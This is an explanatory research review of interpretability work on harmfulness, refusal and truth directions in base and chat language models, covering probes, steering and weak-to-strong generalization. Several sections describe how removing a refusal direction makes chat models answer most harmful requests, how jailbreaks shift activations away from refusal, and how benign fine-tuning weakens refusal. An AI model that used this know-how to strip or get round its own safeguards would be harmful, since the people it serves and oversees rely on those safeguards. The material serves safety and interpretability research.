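# Are harmfulness, refusal and truthfulness more salient than task skills in base language models?

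## What it means for a concept to be salient in a base model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers train it on a very large body of text, and in the process it learns to compute many properties of what it reads, such as the topic, the tone and perhaps whether a statement is true. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, are especially interested in a few of these properties. If a model already separates true statements from false ones and harmful requests from innocent ones, then making it honest and harmless may take only a rough indication of which distinction it should act on. Researchers call such a concept *salient*. Whether harmfulness, refusal and truthfulness are salient before any safety training, and more so than skills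 such as arithmetic, coding and factual recall, is an empirical question. The answer depends on the kind of model and on how one defines "salient".

### Base models and chat models

*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) divides the usual training of a language model into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in web pages, textbooks, academic papers and code. Some developers end this stage with "mid-training" on a smaller, better selection of text. A **base model** is a model that has only been pre-trained.

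In post-training, developers teach the base model to follow instructions by training it on instructions paired with good responses. Each pair is formatted with a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's. Developers often then train the model to favour responses that people preferred over ones they rejected. The result is a **chat model** (Chan and colleagues call this an "instruct LLM"). The model normally learns to refuse during post-training, because developers include harmful requests paired with refusals in the training data.

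A chat model has been trained on many examples of refusal, so if refusal is salient in its internals, that training may be the cause. Finding out which concepts pre-training alone makes salient requires a base model.

However, base models are hard to test by asking them questions. Chan and colleagues point out that pre-training rewards plausible continuations rather than correct ones. A textbook sometimes prints a wrong answer and then explains the mistake, and a base model given a question may do the same. A false answer is therefore weak evidence about whether the model distinguishes truth from falsehood, so researchers look at its internal computations instead.

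### Activations, directions and probes

At every layer, and for every token, a model computes a list of several thousand numbers. That list is an **activation**, and one can picture it as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. To look for a concept, a researcher collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, records the activation at (say) the last token of each, and averages within the two groups. Writing $h$ for an activation and $y$ for the label, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the difference of means as

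$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \mu_1 = \mathbb{E}[h \mid y=1], \quad \mu_0 = \mathbb{E}[h \mid y=0].$$

The line along which $\Delta\mu$ points is a **direction** for the concept.

A **linear probe** is a classifier that predicts a property from an activation $h$ by comparing a weighted sum, $w^\top h$, with a threshold. The weights $w$ can be $\Delta\mu$ itself, or they can also account for the spread within each class. The Fisher discriminant does this in closed form by multiplying $\Delta\mu$ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which reduces the weight on dimensions where examples of the same class vary widely. Logistic regression, the most common way to fit a probe, tends toward similar weights when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and there are many labeled examples.

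Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its **AUROC**, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

**Steering** uses the same direction, adding it to the model's activations or removing it while the model runs, to see whether behaviour changes. This tests whether later layers use the direction, which a probe can't show because it only measures the activations.

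### The salience hypothesis

The best-known version of the idea examined here comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), which considers future models whose work people can no longer check, such as a million lines of complicated code. Human labels for such work would contain many errors. To simulate such flawed labels, Burns and colleagues had small models label data, then trained much larger base models from the GPT-4 family on those labels.

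The large model might learn to copy its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, because it is trained to match them. Burns and colleagues gave a reason to hope it would do better. A model that can write complicated code should already represent whether the code does what the user wanted. The labels then only have to "elicit what the strong model already knows" rather than teach the concept, and labels that are often wrong may be good enough to pick it out. On this view, weak labels suffice where the strong model already has a salient representation of the task.

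To measure success they defined the **performance gap recovered** (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{method}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the performance of the weak supervisor, $P_{\text{method}}$ that of the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels, and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ that of the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the method reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75. The PGR is 0 if the strong model only matches its supervisor and negative if it does worse. When the supervisor is close to the ceiling, the denominator is small and a change of one percentage point can change the PGR a lot, so comparisons between easy and hard tasks need some care.

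This argument applies to chess or essay grading as much as to safety. The comparison with skills matters because wrong or missing labels leave several interpretations open, and the learner may settle on the most salient concept that roughly fits. A moderately salient concept of truth could be enough in a dataset where no other concept competes with it, but useless in one where a more salient concept also fits. Burns and colleagues listed "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among the open problems.

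### Four meanings of the word

Many papers treat a concept as salient if a probe can learn to read it from few labels. Burns and colleagues suggested a similar test as one possible measure, which is how well a linear probe performs on the base model's activations before any fine-tuning. This standard is strict. On a set of language tasks, probes trained with correct labels on the final layer averaged 72% accuracy, while retraining the whole model on the same labels gave 82%, so a linear probe on that layer missed part of what the base model could contribute to those tasks. Final accuracy also doesn't show how much data the probe needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that includes this effort, which is roughly the length of the shortest message that could convey all the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message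 is shorter when the activations encode a property strongly and regularly, so two properties with the same final accuracy can still have different scores.

Salience can also mean that **the concept accounts for much of the variation in activations**. A network can fully represent and use a concept that is not salient in this sense. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured the share of the total variance that the concept's value alone predicts (the $R^2$ of a regression from the concept to the activations). They trained small networks from scratch, not pretrained language models, to report two properties of a string of bits. The easy property was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and both outputs counted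 equally in the task, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A plot of the two largest dimensions of variation showed two clusters sorted by the easy property, with hardly any sign of the hard one.

In a more demanding sense, a concept is salient if **steering along it changes the model's behaviour**. Good probe performance does not guarantee this. Sadeghi and Becker compared a family of directions in three chat models, ranging from a close relative of the Fisher discriminant to the difference of means. They held the disturbance to unrelated text constant, so that no direction could steer better just because it was applied more strongly. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that detected the concept best was never the one that steered best in any of the three models. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference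 of means.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation of why a readable concept may do little when pushed. They worked with 50 concepts in four language models listed under the names of their base releases (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), and wrote the effect of a small push as a product of three factors:

- *capacity*, how sensitive the model's output is to any movement in that direction;
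- *responsiveness*, which is low when the words that express the concept have almost no probability in the present context, or already have nearly all of it;
- *alignment*, whether the push raises those words or some others.

Because the factors multiply, one low value can weaken or reverse the effect of steering. Low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while poor alignment could make steering toward a concept suppress that concept. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. A base model that continues a harmful request as though it were a web page may assign almost no probability to "I cannot", so a steering experiment on refusal could fail because of the context, regardless of what the model represents about harm.

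Steering can also fail because a concept is present only in a nonlinear form. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) distinguishes such concepts, for which the difference of means fails, from those that a straight line captures. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a direction for a place's continent raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.77, while directions for concepts related to odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than 0.01.

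The meaning closest to the hypothesis is that **a learner finds the concept even with weak labels or none**. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a case where this fails. They asked a base model to label which of two poems was better, in a dataset where the "better" poem was always the one that contained the word "sun", and gave it no examples of the rule. Their label-free method did no better than chance. The presence of a particular word is one of the easiest properties of a text to detect, and a probe with a handful of correct labels would presumably have found this one at once, but nothing in the task singled that word out. Label-free methods can also find a different concept from the intended one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues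 (2026) asked a base model whether political claims were factually correct, and most of their label-free methods sorted the claims by political leaning instead.

This report uses the last sense, which is the one that matters for the alignment hope. Salience here means how readily a model's representations lead a learner to a concept when labels are few, wrong or absent. Probe scores, variance and steering are indirect evidence of salience, and some are stronger evidence than others.

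### A toy example

A model with two dimensions can show how these meanings differ. Suppose its activations encode concept A on the horizontal axis and concept B on the vertical axis. Each concept is present in half of the texts, independently of the other. On each axis, the values within each class have a standard deviation of 0.5. The class means are at −3 and +3 for A, and at −1 and +1 for B.

| | Concept A | Concept B |
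|---|---|---|
| Distance between class means | 6 | 2 |
| Accuracy of the best probe | about 100% | 97.7% |
| AUROC of the best probe | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Variance along its axis | 9.25 | 1.25 |
| Share of all variance the concept explains | 86% | 10% |

The best threshold for B is 0, which is two standard deviations from each class mean. Since the scatter is normal, this gives an accuracy of 97.7%. For A, the threshold is six standard deviations from each mean, so there are almost no errors. The variance along each axis is the square of half the distance between the means plus the variance of the scatter, which is 9 + 0.25 = 9.25 for A and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for B.

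The two concepts therefore score almost the same on probes, but A has more than seven times the variance of B. Principal component analysis is a standard method that finds the direction along which the data vary most. Because it uses no labels, it returns the horizontal axis whether the researcher wanted A or B.

A small number of labels can fail to isolate the direction for B. Suppose we draw a line between the activations of one text with B and one without it. Half the time the two texts also differ on A, and the line then points mostly along A.

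The damage from wrong labels depends on the kind of error. If a labeller makes purely random mistakes about B, the difference of means gets shorter but, given enough examples, still points along B. If the labeller instead answers correctly about B on four-fifths of the texts and mistakenly reports A on the rest, the labels are 90% accurate, because A and B agree half the time by chance. Although the difference of means is then larger on the vertical axis (B, 1.6) than on the horizontal axis (A, 1.2), texts differ so much more on A that A dominates the score, and the classifier is right about B only 51% of the time. The Fisher discriminant, given the same labels, reduces the weight of the horizontal axis and reaches about 96%, which is more accurate than the labels themselves. Against a ceiling of 97.7%, the Fisher discriminant has a PGR of about 0.7 and the difference of means a PGR of about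 −5.

The representation and the labels were identical in both cases, and only the learning method differed. Salience in the sense relevant here therefore depends on both the representation and the learning method, so a claim that some concept "is salient in the model" is incomplete unless it specifies the method.

We also can't tell from the two clouds of points what steering would do, because that depends on the later layers. If those layers use only the vertical axis, steering along B changes the output a great deal, but steering along A has no effect, however prominent A is in the activations.

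### Three threats to comparing safety traits with skills

Suppose a probe on a base model reaches an AUROC of 0.99 for harmful requests and 0.80 for whether a worked sum is correct. The gap could mean that harmfulness is more salient, but it has at least three other possible explanations.

Harmful requests tend to contain particular words, such as those for weapons, poisons and stolen passwords. A probe can score very well by detecting this vocabulary, even if the activations don't represent harmfulness itself. Vocabulary doesn't help in the same way to distinguish correct sums from incorrect ones, which may differ by only one digit. Shafran and Geva note that, more generally, a structure found in activations may reflect only correlations in the data. A text-only baseline, a classifier given only the words of the input, gives some idea of how much of a probe's score vocabulary could explain.

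If safety concepts appear more salient than skills, the reason could be that they are easier to compute. Recognizing that a request for a bomb recipe is harmful takes less computation than checking a long multiplication. A low probe score for arithmetic may mean only that the model cannot do the arithmetic, so there is no hidden answer to find. Choosing tasks that the model does equally well is not enough to solve this problem. In the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained, the simpler property accounted for more of the variance in the representations even though accuracy on both properties was perfect. Training the harder property first narrowed the gap, but the simpler one still dominated. Their networks were tiny, so the result may not fully carry over to language models.

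How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who wants a filter for plainly harmful requests doesn't need to know why harmfulness stands out. But the hope that Burns and colleagues described concerns cases that people cannot judge, such as whether a huge program contains something dangerous. In those cases harmfulness may be as hard to compute as any skill, so an advantage that comes from easy examples would offer little reassurance.

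**Assistant transcripts in the training data.** Recent base models have been partly trained on assistant transcripts, which weakens the case for testing them as models that were never trained as assistants. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly released family of models, reports what the base model saw in roughly the last 100 billion tokens of mid-training. About 1.1% came from Tülu 3, a collection of instructions with model responses, and 5% from Flan, an older instruction dataset. Roughly another 8% was written-out reasoning, much of it generated by other language models. The developers included this material to prepare the model for post-training, and separated the messages with blank lines instead of the usual chat markers. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), that collection includes safety examples, so the base model was very likely trained on text in which an assistant declines harmful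 requests.

Most developers publish much less about their data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on the output of other language models, and treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as a relatively clean alternative. Of the concepts at issue, refusal is the most exposed to this contamination, because assistants refuse in stock phrases that a model can learn from transcripts. People wrote about truth and harm long before AI assistants existed.

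## Steering experiments on chat models: refusal and harmfulness

The best-known evidence that a safety behaviour can have a simple internal form comes from steering chat models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction in each that controlled whether the model refused a request. Later experiments found that many directions can control refusal, and that a model's representation of harm is at least partly separate from its decision to refuse. Unless noted otherwise, the models in this section are chat models, some of which researchers trained further.

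### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, at many layers and at each of the chat-template tokens that follow the request. These tokens are a natural place to look for a decision to refuse, because the model has read the whole request and is about to begin its answer. Each combination of layer and token gave a candidate direction. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on held-out instructions while having little effect on the model in other respects.

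Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse fewer harmful ones. Together, these results are causal evidence that later layers use the direction to help determine whether the model refuses.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) replicated the causal test's result in twelve independently built models with one billion parameters each, all given the same safety training. The models failed to refuse plainly worded harmful requests 26% of the time on average, and 94% of the time with the direction removed. Removing a random direction in three of the models changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, so the effect doesn't come from merely disturbing the activations.

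In one model they also added a refusal direction in graded amounts, from minus two to plus two standard deviations of its normal variation. The share of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals) that the model did not refuse fell at every step, from 74% through 48% to 21%. Their automatic judge overcounts compliance on such prompts, so these percentages are too high, but the steady decline suggests that the direction changes refusal gradually rather than switching it on or off.

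### Many directions with one effect

A direction that controls refusal need not be the only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for further directions with gradient-based optimization instead of averaging. They looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Such a region, which they call a concept cone, consists of all the combinations

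$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the basis directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are at right angles to one another. Because no $\lambda_i$ is negative, every direction in the cone pushes toward refusal. To check a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and measured what happened to refusal when they removed each one. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

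Five dimensions are very few in a space of several thousand, so the finding is mostly consistent with the idea that a small part of the space controls refusal. But it shows that the model has more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that two directions at right angles can still interact. Changing the activation along one may alter how much of the other is present a few layers later, so a right angle between two directions is weak evidence that they belong to separate mechanisms.

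Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of prompt. Some categories concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others contain requests the model can't carry out, requests too vague to answer, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

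Most of these directions subtract the same set of harmless prompts, which can raise the cosines between them. Suppose the average activations of two kinds of refused prompt and of the shared harmless set are all equally far apart. They then form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions from the harmless corner meet at 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.5, even if the two kinds of refused prompt have nothing in common except that they differ from the harmless set. A typical value of 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore about what one might see without any shared representation of refusal.

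Steering gives better evidence that the directions have something in common. Joad and colleagues steered three chat models along each direction and tested them on 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal. Every direction made the models refuse more often, both on prompts they should refuse and on prompts they should answer. The style of refusal differed, with some directions producing statements of policy and others producing requests for clarification. Both refusal rates were close to their maximum at the reported strengths, which could hide some differences between directions.

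This steering raised both rates together, so it did not make the models better at telling which requests to refuse. Removing the safety direction separated the categories more clearly. It largely eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused around 30% to 50% of prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A core set of features was active in many kinds of refusal, and many others were specific to particular styles or subjects.

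Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided the problem of the shared harmless set. They compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 groups of four closely matched prompts. One prompt in a group might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another might ask for the number of a real person whose privacy the model should protect. Each of these two prompts has its own control, a minimally edited version that the model can properly answer. They kept only the groups in which all six models (three chat models and a further-trained version of each) refused and answered as intended.

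The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Because each direction was computed by subtracting its own controls, this is stronger evidence of a shared component than the cosines between Joad and colleagues' categories. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on the "I don't know" prompts, but a probe trained on the "I don't know" prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing gives 50%.

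If a model also uses a direction when asked about a person it has no information about, that direction is unlikely to represent harm. This matters for the alignment hope because a model can represent that it is about to decline a request without representing what makes the request dangerous.

### The harmfulness direction

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmfulness from refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. In an ordinary comparison, the model refuses nearly all of the harmful requests and answers nearly all of the harmless ones, so the resulting direction could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture.

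They read the activations of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template. The second position comes after the markers that close the user's turn, and the model computes the first word of its answer there. The model has access to the whole request at both positions.

Next, Zhao and colleagues sorted plainly worded requests into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Refused harmful requests and answered harmless requests served as reference clusters. In the other two groups, the model mistakenly answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. These groups are informative because they distinguish harmfulness from refusal.

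| Request | Model's response | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | (reference) | (reference) |
| Harmless | Answers | (reference) | (reference) |
| Harmful | Answers | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless | Refuses | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations at the last token of the request group by harmfulness, whatever the model goes on to do. At the end of the template they group by response, which is unsurprising because the model is about to write either "Sorry" or the start of an answer. The grouping by harmfulness is the new finding, and among the neighbouring positions that Zhao and colleagues checked, it appeared only at the request's last token.

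The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, taken at the request's last token, gives a **harmfulness direction**. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2 its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. Two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine near 0.01, so the two are slightly related. The low value may not mean much by itself, because Zhao and colleagues measured the directions at different tokens, whose activations differ for many reasons, and because directions at right angles can still interact.

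Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test, called reply inversion, in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They describe what the user wants, ask whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that judges the request harmful therefore has to begin with a word it might use in agreeing to a request, instead of the "No" it might use in refusing one.

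| The user wants to make | No steering | Toward harmful | Away from harmful | Toward refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | "No" | "Certainly" | | "No" |
| A bomb | "Certainly" | | "No" | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction to the question about the cake changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as though the model now represented baking as dangerous. If the direction only made words of refusal more likely, the answer would have stayed "No". The refusal direction produced "No" in both rows. For the bomb, this replaced the correct answer with one that means harmless, the opposite of what a representation of harm should do.

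The test leaves some doubt about the refusal direction. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' forum post pointed out in a comment that answering "No" is not a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work at a shallow level, by producing words that convey refusal in context. They expected mixed behaviour if the prompt did not demand one of the two words. So the experiment gives clearer evidence for a harmfulness direction distinct from refusal than for any deeper account of what refusal is.

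The separation between harmfulness and refusal may explain how some jailbreaks work. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally moved activations away from the refusal cluster, but for some of those prompts the activations stayed on the harmful side. In these cases the model answers even though it still represents the request as harmful. Other jailbreaks may also weaken the representation of harm. *HARC* (2026) describes jailbreaks as suppressing both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model starts to answer, and proposes a training method that ties the two together.

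Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster that its activation falls into. They found it broadly comparable, across types of jailbreak, to Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model trained to recognize unsafe content. The largest reported gap was on persuasion jailbreaks that had succeeded against Qwen2. Latent Guard detected 75% of them and Llama Guard 3 detected 17.8%. These prompts are all harmful, so the figures don't measure false alarms, but Zhao and colleagues also reported that Latent Guard was especially good at recognizing harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

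### Harmfulness when refusal weakens

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, further training might change one and leave the other alone. Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained models to comply with harmful requests and the harmfulness clusters barely moved. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines the more common case in which a company adapts a chat model with ordinary, harmless data and the model refuses less reliably as a side effect.

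One study trained 138 versions of eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on general instructions, programming tasks, mathematics problems or medical questions. In 84 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general instructions usually had this effect, but training on narrow tasks usually did not.

Before any of this training, Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes for harmfulness on the original chat models, at the same two positions that Zhao and colleagues had used. They then froze the probes and applied them unchanged to the new versions. A newly fitted probe would only have shown that the information was still present somewhere. A frozen one also tests whether the model still represents it in the same way. They measured the distance between the two classes as

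$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score of harmful requests} - \text{mean score of harmless requests}}{\text{pooled standard deviation of the scores}},$$

and divided the value in the new version by the value in the original model. A ratio of 1 means that nothing was lost.

At the end of the request, the ratio stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 and the AUROC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, the ratio fell as compliance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.87. Harmful requests shifted toward the harmless side there, and those the model answered shifted the furthest.

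The table below gives median ratios, including those from three further checks.

| Test | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | End of template, refusal weakened | End of template, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests like those used to fit the probes | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Matched safe and unsafe prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from unseen sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
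| A probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The bottom row, the length of the request, is a control. Fine-tuning disturbs the end of the template in general, which makes even length harder to read there. But the drop was larger for harmfulness than for length in the versions that refused less, and smaller in the others, so the drop for harmfulness is tied to refusal in particular.

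As with any probe, these results don't show whether the models use the information. The near-perfect scores also depend on the choice of requests. When the harmful and harmless requests came from sources the probes had never seen, the AUROC was only 0.83 to 0.96 in the original models. When the harmless requests were written to look harmful, it was 0.67 to 0.93. With its threshold unchanged, the probe at the end of the request detected only 27% to 51% of the harmful requests from new sources, so some of what it had learned must have been specific to the original collections.

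### What the last token of a request gives away

One candidate for that "something specific" is punctuation. Chang and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction in the same way as Zhao and colleagues, from activations at the last token of the instruction. They had 75 independently pretrained models with one billion parameters, all turned into chat models by the same safety training. For each one they asked how much of a prompt's score along the harmfulness direction they could predict from the identity of its last token alone. The measure is

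$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_t n_t\,(\bar p_t - \bar p)^2}{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2},$$

where $p_i$ is the score of prompt $i$, $\bar p$ is the average over all prompts, and $\bar p_t$ is the average over the $n_t$ prompts that end in token $t$. If all prompts with the same last token had the same score, $\eta^2$ would be 1.

In 71 of the 75 models, $\eta^2$ was between 0.97 and 0.99, so the supposed harmfulness score almost entirely reflected how the prompt ended. The likely reason is that 84% of the harmful instructions Chang and colleagues used to compute the direction ended in a word, compared with only 19% of the harmless ones. (The rest presumably ended in a punctuation mark.) Classifying instructions by their endings alone would have been more than 80% accurate on a balanced set. In the remaining four models, the last token explained just 3% to 5% of the variance, and Chang and colleagues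 could not identify what the direction measured.

This is a small example of the salience problem described earlier. Every label was correct, but the difference of means mostly captured a different property that happened to fit the labels and was very prominent at that token.

Punctuation could also explain the clustering at the end of the request. If the harmful requests that a model answered came from collections with the same punctuation as those it refused, they would fall into the same cluster for that reason alone, and the table of four groups would look the same. Reply inversion is harder to explain by punctuation. Pushing a model toward "this text ends without a full stop" shouldn't make it reply that baking a cake could cause harm, so the direction that Zhao and colleagues used probably contained at least some representation of harm. Their models were also several times larger than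 those of Chang and colleagues, and may represent harm more strongly.

The fine-tuning result is somewhere in between. Cao and colleagues took some of their harmful requests from AdvBench and some of their harmless ones from Alpaca, both of which Chang and colleagues also used. They matched requests by length, which doesn't control for how the requests end, and a model's representation of a full stop may well survive fine-tuning. But a probe on the average over all tokens of the request, which should depend much less on the final token, kept at least 90% of its separation. The results on matched safe and unsafe prompts and on unseen sources also suggest that the probes detect more than endings. Harmfulness probably stays readable when refusal weakens, but the AUROC of 0.9987 exaggerates how well.

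Chang and colleagues ran the same check on the refusal direction at the end of the template, where the request's last token explained 19% to 57% of the variance. They then compared pairs of models from different pretraining runs on the same data. The model with the higher refusal score on a prompt tended to be less likely to comply with it, with a correlation of about 0.58, and removing the effect of the last token barely changed this correlation. For the harmfulness direction, the corresponding correlation never exceeded 0.14 in magnitude.

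### Differences between categories

The studies seem to disagree about whether harmfulness or refusal is more uniform. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also found that subcategories of harm share some structure but do not converge on a single direction. However, Joad and colleagues found clearly distinct directions for different categories of refusal.

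Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of categories. Zhao and colleagues compared kinds of harm, all of which lead to refusal on safety grounds. Joad and colleagues included requests that are vague or beyond the model's abilities, and found the largest differences between these and the safety categories. Their method also contrasts prompts on different subjects, so the directions may partly reflect subject matter. Steering with the distinct directions had nearly the same effect. The findings are compatible if a chat model has many representations of what is wrong with a request, which contribute to a more uniform tendency to decline.

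A concept that is uniform across topics is easier to find with few labels. If someone labels only requests about weapons, the refusal direction should carry over to requests about fraud, while the harmfulness direction might carry over less well. This would make refusal more salient than harmfulness in a chat model. But refusal matters less for alignment, because it is a product of the model's training, and the hope is that a concept of harm can help in cases that training did not cover.

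### Why control does not establish salience

A direction can control behaviour without being easy to find. As in the toy example, it need not be prominent. A refusal direction could account for a tiny share of the variation in activations and still determine the model's first word. Arditi and colleagues had correct labels, and from many candidates they chose the direction that changed refusal the most. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether a learner with poor labels or none would find the same direction.

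The small number of labels needed is more encouraging. Arditi and colleagues used 128 instructions of each kind, and Joad and colleagues used only 32. When Chang and colleagues split their instructions into random halves and computed a refusal direction from each, the prompt scores from the two directions had correlations of 0.993 to 0.999. But a stable direction may not represent the intended concept. Chang and colleagues' harmfulness directions were at least as reproducible, even across most pairs of separately pretrained models, yet they mostly tracked how a prompt ended.

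These experiments also didn't test a skill alongside refusal or harmfulness, so they don't show whether either is *more* salient than arithmetic or coding. The closest comparison is the control for length. In the original chat models, Cao and colleagues could read the length of a request at the end of the template with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94, compared with 1.000 for harmfulness. But length is not a skill, and splitting requests at the median length puts many of them right next to the boundary, where errors are most likely.

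A steering comparison would give refusal an unfair advantage over most skills. Models refuse in a few stock phrases, so adding one fixed vector to the activations can produce a refusal to any request, but it can't produce the right answers to a set of different sums because each sum needs a different answer. A fairer experiment would steer a property of a skill that stays the same across problems, such as whether a worked answer is correct. It would estimate the directions for refusal and for that property from the same number of labels and apply them with equal strength.

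The biggest limitation is that safety training had already taught every model tested to treat harmful requests differently. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose chat models because these are the models people use, which was sensible for building a detector. They leave open whether safety training gives a model a deeper understanding of harm or mainly teaches it when to refuse. Cao and colleagues cite work in which harmfulness was already readable in base models, while Chang and colleagues note that earlier studies have not settled whether the structure behind refusal exists before post-training.

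## Refusal and truth in base models compared with their chat versions

A chat model differs from its base model only in post-training, so comparing the two can show which traits were there before. Post-training leaves the direction that separates true statements from false ones almost unchanged. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, but in most of the models tested, the direction that controls refusal in the chat version is largely new. It is hard to tell how much of the base models' refusal comes from assistant transcripts in their pre-training data.

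### Refusals before assistant training

Researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only during post-training. In 2024, interpretability researchers tested this assumption on three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They presented harmful and harmless instructions in a dialogue format, with a user's turn followed by an assistant's. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

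On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. Their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. Base models often produce confused text, and some of it could begin with "I'm sorry" by accident, but this would happen about equally often after both kinds of request. The gap between 48% and 3% means the base models must have picked up some difference between the requests, even if it was only vocabulary.

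The researchers then used 32 pairs of instructions to compute a refusal direction from each base model and each chat model. Adding a direction from either version made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests and many harmless ones. In Gemma and Qwen, removing the refusal direction almost completely stopped the base model from refusing. The researchers concluded that these two base models already use the representation that controls refusal in their chat versions, and that post-training mostly strengthens it.

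The results for LLaMA 1 7B were different. It refused about half of the harmful requests in short, blunt sentences, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's own direction often produced what the researchers called "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand the request or know how to help. Removing the base model's direction did not stop either model from refusing, but removing Vicuna's own direction did stop Vicuna.

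Post-training may therefore have changed more in LLaMA 1 than in the other two. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, which could make any steering result harder to interpret. Its incompetent refusals may reflect ordinary text, since people often write that they don't know how to do something. Son and colleagues found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share much of their direction in chat models. Post-training could build safety refusals partly from ordinary statements of ignorance, though none of these experiments tested that.

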